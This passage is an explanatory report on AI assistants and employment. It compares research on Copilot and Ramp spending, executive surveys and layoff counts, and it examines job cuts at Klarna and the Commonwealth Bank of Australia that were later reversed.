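To isolate the effect of AI assistants on staffing, researchers would need to know which contact centers had installed one, how many contacts each center received, and how many hours staff worked on them, before and after installation. Payroll and tax records supply headcounts or hours, but they don't show which centers installed an assistant or how many contacts each received.

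## What happens to hiring when companies adopt AI

Payroll records don't show which employers use AI, but software vendors know which companies have bought their products, and payment firms can see which companies pay AI vendors. Two research teams linked these sales and payment records to data on staff, and their results seem to contradict each other. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that large companies hired fewer technical staff after buying an AI coding assistant. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that companies spending heavily on AI later employed about 10% more people.

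Both teams took their staff figures from Revelio Labs, a data company that reconstructs firms' workforces from public online profiles, so different sources of staff data can't explain the disagreement. But the teams studied different kinds of company, measured different things, and handled selection effects differently.

### Adopters were already growing

Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 companies, 62% of which had bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot by June 2025. These adopters had grown by an average of 10.5% in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4% for the rest. They were also more than twice as large. Copilot did not go on sale to companies until January 2023, so it can't have caused either difference.

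The other study shows a similar pattern. The median heavy spender on AI had grown by 8.9% in the year before adoption, while the median company that never adopted had grown by 1.6% in the year to December 2024. If both had kept growing at those rates for two more years, the heavy spender would have ended about 15% ahead even if AI had no effect. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of adopters and 9.5% of the others. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a letter that accompanied the study, says that who funds a company is a better predictor of its AI use than its sector is.

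Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used annual reports to score how deeply companies had adopted AI. Technology companies made up two-thirds of those using it in production. Within that sector, adoption was higher at companies with more employees and at those with a higher market value relative to their assets, which usually means investors expect them to grow.

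Selection can bias a comparison of AI adopters and non-adopters in either direction. Raymond and Dillon showed this by comparing the two groups before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to non-adopters, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%. The adopters had hired heavily in the technology boom of 2021, then slowed hiring and kept most of the new staff. A researcher could have concluded that AI destroys jobs by looking only at hiring, or that it creates them by looking only at headcount.

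### Contract dates as a natural experiment

To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews, which made some companies adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

All 5,414 companies already managed their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub Copilot is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the email trial tested. Before programmers in a large company can use a new tool, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to vet the vendor and agree on a price, and getting them together for a single purchase takes time. But the same people already meet GitHub's sales staff at set intervals, usually once a year, to review the existing contract, and they can consider Copilot then much more easily. Even before Copilot existed, companies saved their decisions for these reviews. The share adding GitHub licenses rose from about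 10% to 40% around the review date.

A company with a review in February 2023 had a convenient chance to buy Copilot nine months before one with a review in November. The companies had settled these dates before Copilot went on sale. Raymond and Dillon used the schedule that GitHub had on file in December 2022, so managers' hiring plans for 2023 could not have influenced it. The review dates were therefore roughly random, which makes this a natural experiment.

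The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs in the same month. Rising interest rates or a slump in technology hiring would affect both groups, so neither should distort the comparison.

The method depends on three conditions. One is that the review changes whether companies adopt Copilot, which the researchers could check directly. Before a review, about 4% of the companies without Copilot bought it each month, and that share jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for one.

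The comparison also requires companies with early and late reviews to follow similar trends. The two groups had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff, but the companies with early reviews were larger because GitHub's sales teams had pursued their biggest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews stayed in the same months. The results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed trends to differ by company size and industry.

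The last condition, that a review affects hiring only through Copilot, is the hardest to verify. If companies also set their hiring budgets around the time of the review, the budget could be the real cause of a change in hiring. To check this, the researchers pretended that each company's review had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring. They also looked at accountants, whom a coding assistant should not affect, and found no fall in hiring after the real reviews.

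The check with earlier dates is limited because the researchers could follow companies for only two quarters, and most of the decline after the real reviews came later. Two quarters after the pretend reviews, technical hiring was about 3% lower, compared with about 5% after the real ones, and chance could explain either figure. The evidence from accountants is stronger because the researchers could follow them for a full year.

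### Fewer junior programmers

A year after a review, companies hired 7.6% fewer technical staff per month than those still waiting for one. This average covers every reviewed company, whether or not it bought Copilot, so it corresponds to the access effect in the email trial. As in that trial, the researchers then attributed the whole difference to the companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. They estimated that Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring at these companies by 29%, from about 55 people to 39.

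The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The 7.6% fall is statistically significant, but the monthly estimates are significant only in the eleventh and twelfth months. The 95% confidence interval for the 29% figure runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Most reviews are annual, so few companies could still have been waiting for one a year after the launch, which probably adds to the uncertainty.

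The evidence on whose hiring fell is stronger. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read descriptions of technical jobs from before Copilot and estimate how much of each job was coding. Software engineers scored highest, at 47%, and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and physical products, scored 5%. The researchers divided eight technical roles into four that involve more coding and four that involve less. After a review, junior hiring in the first group fell by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern.

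At the companies that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change detectably. The share of junior technical recruits who entered coding-heavy roles fell from 72% to 52%. This pattern makes a general hiring freeze a less likely explanation, because a freeze would probably reduce hiring across the technical teams.

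Companies continued to hire about as many experienced software engineers, but chose more qualified people. New recruits had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. This happened even though novices usually gain most from an assistant in trials. Raymond and Dillon suggest that experienced engineers with Copilot may now do the well-defined, easily separated coding tasks that they would often have delegated to junior programmers. Experienced engineers also do design and coordination, which Copilot did not take over.

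### Staff who stayed

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in separations or in total technical headcount. A fall in hiring takes a long time to show up in headcount. The average company in the sample had 823 technical staff and hired 17.7 a month. If it hired 7.6% fewer for a year, it would have about 16 fewer people, or 2% of its technical staff. The researchers estimated that headcount fell 1.6%, which is consistent with that arithmetic but too small to distinguish from zero. They calculate that the gap would take about two years to become detectable.

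The evidence on separations is also uncertain. For the average company that had reached its review, the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. For those that adopted because of the review, the estimate is much less precise, with an interval from a 28% fall to an 89% rise. The study found no sign of layoffs, but it can't rule them out at these companies.

Raymond and Dillon had no data on output, so they also can't show whether the companies delivered the same software with fewer people. Managers may have stopped recruiting juniors because they expected Copilot to do more than it did. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies were responding to real productivity gains or to expectations. If expectations caused some of the fall in junior hiring, companies may later return to hiring juniors or run short of experienced engineers.

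Data on the work itself give reason not to assume that output held up or grew. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of coding activity, project tasks and calendars at 718 companies that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools made coding more productive, but software output and employment did not change to the same extent. With agents, code review caused delays because it took longer and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. The companies chose when to adopt, so selection may affect the estimates.

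Copilot is also only one of several reasons technical hiring has fallen. Across Raymond and Dillon's whole sample, average quarterly hiring fell from 55.3 people in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. By coincidence this is also a fall of 29%, but it includes companies that never bought Copilot and the effects of everything else that happened in those years. The researchers estimate that Copilot caused about 19% of this decline if it affected only the companies that adopted because of a review, and 51% if every adopter responded the same way. Other possible causes include higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

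Dillon works for Microsoft's research division, and Raymond, who is at MIT, has received a Microsoft fellowship. Microsoft sells Copilot, the product they studied, although a finding that it closes off entry-level jobs would not obviously help sales. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions, so the result may not hold for agents that complete whole programming tasks.

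### Growth among heavy spenders

Kharazian and colleagues measured AI adoption by what companies spent on it. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, can see each payment its customers make to AI vendors. The researchers matched 21,559 American companies to Revelio's staff records from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and 5,633 did.

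The researchers then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, averaged $33.67 per employee a month, and the rest averaged $2.78. They estimate that over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders' headcount averaged 10.2% higher than it would have been without AI, and their entry-level headcount 12% higher. Light spenders' headcount did not change detectably.

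To account for selection, Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with companies in the same spending group that had not yet adopted but later would. This is much better than comparing them with companies that never adopt. Light spenders seemed to gain 6.5% compared with never-adopters, but their change compared with later adopters was −0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The apparent gain came from comparing growing companies with stagnant ones.

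For heavy spenders, the better comparison reduced the estimate only from 12.6% to 10.2%, but some selection bias probably remains. The researchers checked 11 of the months before adoption for differences between earlier and later adopters. They found none among light spenders, but significant differences among heavy spenders in three of those months.

Even if two companies match perfectly before one adopts AI, something else that happens around the time of adoption could explain a later difference in hiring. For example, two startups might each have 27 employees and have grown at the same rate. One raises money from investors in March, buys AI tools in April and hires ten people by the end of the year. The other does the same a year later. Comparing the two at the end of the first year would attribute the ten jobs to AI, although the investors' money may have paid for both the tools and the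 staff. Ramp's customers chose when to start paying for AI, so comparisons between them could have this problem. Contract dates avoid it because a company can't move its review to the month in which it raises money.

The size of the effect also raises doubts about whether AI caused the hiring. The average heavy spender had about 27 employees and initially spent roughly $900 a month on AI, while 10.2% more staff means nearly three extra people. A cheap tool could bring in enough new business to pay for them, and companies may have spent more on AI later. But new funding or a successful product would be a simpler explanation.

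The researchers' definition of heavy spending may add to the bias. They divided a company's AI spending in the first three months by its headcount before adoption. Suppose a company with 20 employees hires ten more in those months and buys AI for all 30. Its spending per employee would look 50% higher than it is, which could move it into the heavy group because it is hiring fast. This can't explain the whole result, since heavy spenders paid about 12 times as much per head as light ones, but it could affect companies near the dividing line.

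The gap between heavy spenders and the comparison companies widened from about 7% after six months to 32% after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that this is because companies need time to learn how to use AI well. But a company growing faster for other reasons would also pull further ahead each month, so the widening gap fits either explanation. The gains were statistically significant in only one group of industries, information, which includes software and internet companies.

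Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, which both supplied data for the paper. The paper describes its result as an association in some places, but its conclusion says the evidence contradicts chief executives who blame layoffs on AI. An average rise in headcount among small, growing companies doesn't show what caused layoffs at any particular large company. The paper and Ramp's letter also advise young people choosing between otherwise similar employers to pick the one that uses AI.

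### Where the two studies agree

| | Raymond and Dillon | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5,414, averaging 8,284 employees | 21,559, with heavy spenders averaging 27 employees |
| Measure of adoption | GitHub Copilot licenses | Payments to AI vendors |
| Comparison | Companies still waiting for a contract review | Companies that adopted later |
| Hiring or headcount | Technical hiring down 29% at companies that adopted because of a review | Total headcount up 10.2% for heavy spenders |
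| No detectable change | Separations and technical headcount | Headcount of light spenders |
| Data end | June 2025 | February 2026 |

The main results in the table don't directly contradict each other. Raymond and Dillon's main result concerns hiring, the flow of people into a company, while Kharazian and colleagues measured headcount, the number of people there at any time. If a company with 100 employees hires 30 people and loses 15 in a year, it ends the year with 115. If it hires only 20 the next year and again loses 15, its hiring has fallen by a third but its headcount has risen to 120.

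Where the studies measured something similar, they mostly agree. Light spenders averaged 193 employees, so they resemble Raymond and Dillon's companies more than heavy spenders do. Neither team found a detectable change in headcount. Among light spenders, the share of entry-level staff fell by about half a percentage point, which fits the shift away from juniors that followed Copilot. The studies conflict mainly over small companies that spend heavily on AI, where Kharazian and colleagues found more entry-level staff.

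Small companies may really respond differently. A startup with more ideas than programmers can use AI to build things it could not otherwise afford, and then hire people to sell them. An established company with a fixed list of projects is more likely to use AI to finish them with fewer recruits. Raymond and Dillon expect that smaller companies might expand more when software gets cheaper.

Raymond and Dillon's design handles selection better because it uses a date that companies could not choose in response to their prospects. However, this approach makes the estimates imprecise, and the study covers only one early tool at large companies. Kharazian and colleagues have newer data, more kinds of AI and narrower confidence intervals. But those intervals account only for chance, and including more companies would not correct a biased comparison.

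Other evidence from young companies also suggests that entry-level jobs do not simply increase when companies adopt AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* that researchers at Harvard and the business school INSEAD compared startups built around AI with other startups. The AI startups had smaller, more senior staffs, and their entry-level hiring was 15% lower. This comparison also has a selection problem, because founders who build AI products may need more specialists anyway.

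A fall in the share of juniors doesn't by itself show that a company employs fewer of them. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that the company tripled in size while juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Across its technical teams, the junior share fell from 21% to 14%. If those teams had also tripled, every 100 technical employees, 21 of them juniors, would have become 300, with 42 juniors.

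### Spending that moved from freelancers to AI

Companies can also buy less labor by no longer using freelancers, which staff records don't show. Ryan Stevens, one of the three researchers behind the Ramp headcount study, examined this in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), using Ramp's payment data from 2021 to 2025. He tracked companies that had paid for work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in both of the first two quarters of 2022, measuring their later spending on those marketplaces and on OpenAI and Anthropic.

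The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI vendors' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

These totals don't show that AI replaced the freelancers. Stevens therefore ranked companies by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces before ChatGPT, assuming that those relying most on freelancers had the most to gain from AI. Using difference-in-differences, he found that these companies cut their marketplace spending most and increased their AI spending most. For every dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces, they spent about three cents more on AI.

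In the next group, the figure was about 30 cents, although that estimate was significant only in the last quarter of the data. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two. That tenfold range is too wide for an employer to use in budgeting for replacing freelancers.

Some of the fall in freelance spending would probably have happened without AI. A company that hired a designer in early 2022 to build a website might not need another one in 2025. Companies that had spent an unusually large share on freelancers also had more room to cut. Stevens notes that the companies that relied most on freelancers spent more on them, relative to the others, in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The later fall was much larger and lasted, but the comparison can't show how much of it AI caused.

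The three cents also covers only the price of the AI. The payment data don't include the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results, or the cost of the engineers and computing needed to run AI inside a company. Suppose a freelancer charged $1,000 for 20 hours of work, and an employee who costs $50 an hour can now do it in six hours with $30 of AI. The company pays $330 instead of $1,000, a saving of 67% rather than the 97% found by counting only the AI. Human labor falls by 14 hours rather than 20, because the employee now does the other six.

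### Looking beyond layoffs

Companies can cut freelance contracts and vacancies more easily than the jobs of people they already employ. A company can stop booking a freelancer, and it can withdraw a vacancy without paying severance or losing anyone who knows the business. It can also shrink quickly without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Before Copilot, about 1.9% of employees at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied left each month. A company that lost people at that rate and hired nobody would be about a fifth smaller after a year.

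If AI assistants are replacing human work, the first signs may be unfilled posts and canceled contracts. The Copilot study supports this for junior programmers, and Stevens's data are weaker evidence of it for freelancers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the weakness in young Americans' employment to slower hiring rather than more departures. The Danish records are a reason for caution, since employment of young workers fell no faster at workplaces that promoted chatbots than at others.

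Layoffs are also a poor early measure because companies make them for many reasons at once. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Fortune (2026) that it has been "notoriously hard" to pin down how much AI is driving the layoffs of recent years. An absence of layoffs is just as hard to interpret, since an employer can instead leave jobs unfilled because of AI, a weak market or both.

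To find out whether an assistant is replacing work, an employer should track vacancies, departures and outside contracts alongside headcount, and compare them with the amount of work completed. Suppose a support team of 20 installs an assistant, then loses two people and doesn't replace them. If an outside agency starts supplying 50 hours of support a week, and a full-time week is 40 hours, the company has removed 80 weekly hours from its payroll but saved at most 30. The payroll would show 18 people whether the assistant or the agency was doing the missing work.

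## What executives say about AI and job cuts

Staff records can show that a company stopped hiring, but not why. Raymond and Dillon could not tell whether companies hired fewer junior programmers because Copilot had raised productivity or because managers expected it to. The managers may know, so other researchers ask them. Their answers are good evidence of what executives believe, what they plan and which reasons they are willing to give, but weak evidence that AI has done the work of people who left, because executives have to guess what would have happened without AI.

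### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the first three panels, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British organizers confirm each respondent's job by phone and don't pay respondents. These precautions matter because impostors can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups, according to research the paper cites.

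The researchers asked executives how adopting AI had affected their company's headcount over the previous three years, and how they expected it to affect headcount over the next three. Respondents could choose no effect, a rise or fall of up to 5%, or a rise or fall of more than 5%.

More than 90% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms so far, although 69% of the firms used it. The average effect was close to zero, with tiny falls in the United States and the United Kingdom and tiny rises in Germany and Australia. Over the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected a small cut and 8% expected a cut of more than 5%. The average expected cut was 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expected a 1.4% cut and Americans a 1.2% cut.

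The researchers calculated these averages by counting every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, but the category for large cuts has no upper limit. If the 8% of executives in it expected a 20% cut, the average cut would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. Likewise, the average cut would be smaller if the few executives who expected large increases had in mind more than 7.5%.

Executives' forecasts of total employment have some predictive value. Yotzov and colleagues compared years of these forecasts with the same firms' actual employment, and in one panel, each extra percentage point of forecast growth was associated with about half a point more actual growth. This doesn't validate executives' forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, because a company can later check whether its headcount fell by 3% but not how much of the fall AI caused.

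The researchers also asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them. About two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which fits the hiring evidence from American companies that bought Copilot. The cut that British executives expected grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% within a year. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their view is probably a better guide than employees' to what companies will do, whether or not AI can do the work.

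### Perceived and computed gains

An executive who believes AI has raised output per worker by 3% may conclude that the company needs about 3% fewer people. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that such beliefs didn't match their other answers.

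The researchers asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, the computed gain in revenue per worker would be 1.5%.

| Average gain in productivity from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
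| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Computed from revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

For a company with 1,000 staff, the 2025 figures equal about 18 posts or about six. The directly reported averages come from the March version of the paper, which had 14 more responses, and the computed averages come from the May revision.

Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is delay. Staff may already work faster while they are still learning and experimenting, and the revenue comes later. The gain that executives reported for 2025 equals the computed gain for 2026, but the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up. Some of the gain may never reach revenue, because staff can use saved time on things that customers won't pay for. According to a paraphrase in Fortune (2026), John Graham of Duke University, one of the researchers,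 has described the gains that executives see as more of a wish than a realized fact.

The computed figure also depends on executives' guesses about AI's effect on revenue rather than on company accounts, so the comparison shows that their answers are inconsistent but doesn't establish the true gain. The wording of the question affects the answer. When Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee rather than output per worker, American executives put AI's effect at less than 0.3% over three years.

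Baslandze and colleagues estimate from the responses that AI would reduce American employment by 501,836 jobs in 2026, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a 95% confidence interval of about 262,000 to 741,000. Companies with at least 500 staff expected an average cut of 0.7%, while smaller ones expected almost no change. When the researchers asked which roles AI would replace, 44% of executives named at least one, 50% said none and 6% were unsure. Office and administrative jobs were the only large group in which executives described AI as replacing work more often than improving it.

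### Cuts made before the tool was in use

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) distinguishes job cuts made in anticipation of AI from cuts made after companies started using it. It draws on a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% reported large cuts tied to AI that they had put to use, according to Cheapism.

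A job cut made in anticipation of AI can't be evidence of substitution, because the assistant has not yet done the work. It also makes substitution harder to measure later. Suppose a company cuts a support team from 20 people to 15 in January and installs an assistant in June. By then the team may have a backlog and be working overtime, so clearing that backlog will look like a gain from the assistant in a comparison of June with December, even though the cut created it. The company has also lost some of the people who could have tested the assistant's answers. Davenport and Srinivasan later advised employers not to base staffing decisions on AI's unproven potential, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. Some employers have since reversed such cuts.

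These results seem to contradict those of Yotzov and colleagues, who found that fewer than one in ten executives had seen any effect on employment. The wording of the questions explains part of the difference, because an executive who cut staff because AI might soon do their work could truthfully say that adopting AI had not affected the number of employees. Wording probably doesn't explain all of it, since most executives in the larger survey also expected no effect over the next three years. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of company. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is the better guide to whole economies, because its panels were designed to represent each country's businesses.

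In an October 2025 Goldman Sachs survey, the bank's own bankers said that 11% of their clients were cutting jobs because of AI, rising to 31% in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. A chief executive who expected to lose one job in 10,000 would be counted in that 99%, but would probably tell Yotzov and colleagues that AI would have no effect.

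### Cuts and returns

If staff cuts showed that AI was doing the work, companies that made them might be expected to earn more from AI. The technology advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. All worked for companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were already testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among companies with higher returns on the technology as among those with modest gains or losses.

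Gartner concludes that layoffs "do not deliver returns", but its survey can't show what the same companies would have earned if they had kept their staff. Struggling companies might be more likely to cut jobs and also less able to use AI well, which would hide any benefit from the cuts. The published comparison also treats a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 20%. The survey covered only companies with some automation, so it doesn't show whether 80% is unusually high.

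The result is still a useful caution against treating layoffs as proof that an assistant works. If companies with poor returns cut jobs about as often as those with good ones, a company's job cuts are almost no evidence of how well its AI performs.

### Why companies name AI, and why they may not

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, studied investment and layoff announcements by listed American companies over five years. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, reports that announcements of AI spending and of AI-related job cuts rose together. Managers who spend heavily face pressure to show a return, and cutting staff is a quick way to produce one.

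Some companies cut jobs to free money for AI before they invested in it. Such a company can truthfully say that AI caused the layoffs even though no software has taken over any of the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the best-known count of American layoffs, said in April that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the jobs themselves (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

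A company may also blame AI to avoid admitting that sales are falling or that it hired too many people. Investors sometimes reward this explanation, as when shares in Block, a payments company, jumped on its announcement of AI-related cuts. But Ma found that the average share price reaction to such announcements was close to zero.

Job cuts often have more than one cause. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has found that companies tend to save layoffs from automation for downturns. A company might have had software for two years that could do some of its clerical work, but cut the posts only when orders fall. The software made the cuts possible and the downturn prompted them, so an announcement that gives only one of these reasons is incomplete.

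Companies that need their staff to adopt AI also have a reason not to tell them that it replaced their coworkers. Ma and colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive, though low productivity may be part of the cause, since people at failing companies have more to complain about.

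A company can avoid mentioning AI by calling its job cuts a restructuring. In November 2025, American employers attributed 20,217 job cuts to restructuring and 6,280 to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Nobody knows how many of the restructuring cuts involved AI.

### Counting layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the firm behind that count, helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is not an independent measure of what caused each cut. CME Group (2026) also advises caution, partly because Challenger doesn't separate cuts due soon from those planned for later.

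| Month | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The AI figure fell by 97% between May and October, then rose more than sixteenfold in a month. AI's ability to do office work can't have changed that way. The monthly figures reflect when companies announced cuts and how they explained them, so they are a poor guide to how much work AI took over in any given month.

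Andy Challenger said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI during the November rise, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) notes that the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble announced a plan that month to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The plan concerns automation in making and moving goods, which is a different technology from an assistant that answers emails.

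Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on Challenger's count. Challenger has counted 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking AI separately in 2023. Employers still cited market and economic conditions more often than AI in 2026, and they announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025.

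Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total through the end of October was about 193,000. Both counts rely on companies' own explanations, so the similar totals don't confirm that AI caused the cuts. Goldman's economists also estimate that construction employment linked to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the usual trend. Lichtenberg warns against weighing this gain against the layoffs, because it is an estimate rather than a headcount and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The construction figure also doesn't show whether an assistant can replace a clerk.

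Both tallies leave out hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. These omissions could be large, since British executives expected most of their reductions to come from hiring less. American executives expected to lose 501,836 jobs to AI in 2026, about 3.5 times the number of announced cuts attributed to it through November. Unannounced reductions could explain the difference, or executives may have expected more from AI than it delivered. Goldman's economists estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month. Their count of announced layoffs averages about 5,000 a month.

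## Job cuts that were reversed, and some that were not

Challenger's count records job cuts when employers announce them, so it doesn't show whether the posts stayed empty. Individual companies offer some evidence. An employer that cuts posts because of an AI assistant often justifies the decision with a number, and later events sometimes show whether that number was right. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both changed course, while the cuts at Salesforce and IBM appear to have lasted.

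### Klarna

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and repeat inquiries were 25% lower. Customers solved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

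The figure of 700 is a believable estimate of the staff needed to handle the chats. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, the monthly working time of some 2,600 people. Chat agents usually serve several customers at once, and 700 agents could have handled the chats if each served an average of just under four. But Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had needed 3,000 agents before it introduced the assistant. Two-thirds of the chats therefore made up less than a quarter of the agents' work, and the rest must have been phone calls, emails or much longer chats.

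The quality figures could partly reflect which chats the assistant handles. Suppose that two-thirds of chats are easy, and that when human agents handle every chat, 10% of customers come back after the easy ones and 40% after the hard ones, for an average of 20%. If the assistant takes the easy chats and 15% of its customers come back, Klarna can truthfully report a 25% drop, even though human agents did better on the same chats. The comparison of two minutes with 11 has the same weakness.

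One month of data could not test whether quality would hold, especially in the cases left for people. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again, and Siemiatkowski acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, as Bussewitz (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

Klarna did not rebuild its old workforce, however. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had directly hired a "small number" of skilled agents and needed people for "complex, sensitive cases" (Joshua Hong, 2026, *'AI rebounding'*). By early 2026 Klarna had raised its estimate of the assistant's work to the equivalent of more than 850 agents, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Klarna was also presenting human support as "VIP treatment" and testing a flexible staffing model to cover busy periods. It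 had gone too far in replacing people, but it still uses the assistant for a large share of the work.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 90 job cuts in July 2025, as Campbell (2025) reported in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*. Forty-five were in the team that answers customers' calls, where the bank had introduced an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

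Even if that number was right, it would account for far fewer than 45 posts. On Australia's standard 38-hour week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so each of the 2,000 calls would have had to take 51 minutes. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that a bank spokesman described the bot as automating simple queries, and calls about those tend to be short. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or the weekly hours of nine people. Allowing for breaks, leave and quiet periods, the saving might come to a dozen posts. The bank may have had other reasons for some of the cuts.

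The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, disputed the number. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. Both accounts could be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff would have had 1,000 more calls a week than before.

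The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes. In August the bank restored the 45 posts and apologized. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). Affected staff could stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

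The bank admitted an error in its staffing assessment but no fault in the bot, which may have been answering simple queries well. It had not established that the work the bot took over added up to whole jobs. To check, it needed the total hours that people spent on calls, including overtime and team leaders' time. Its payroll and phone systems probably already held most of that information.

### Salesforce

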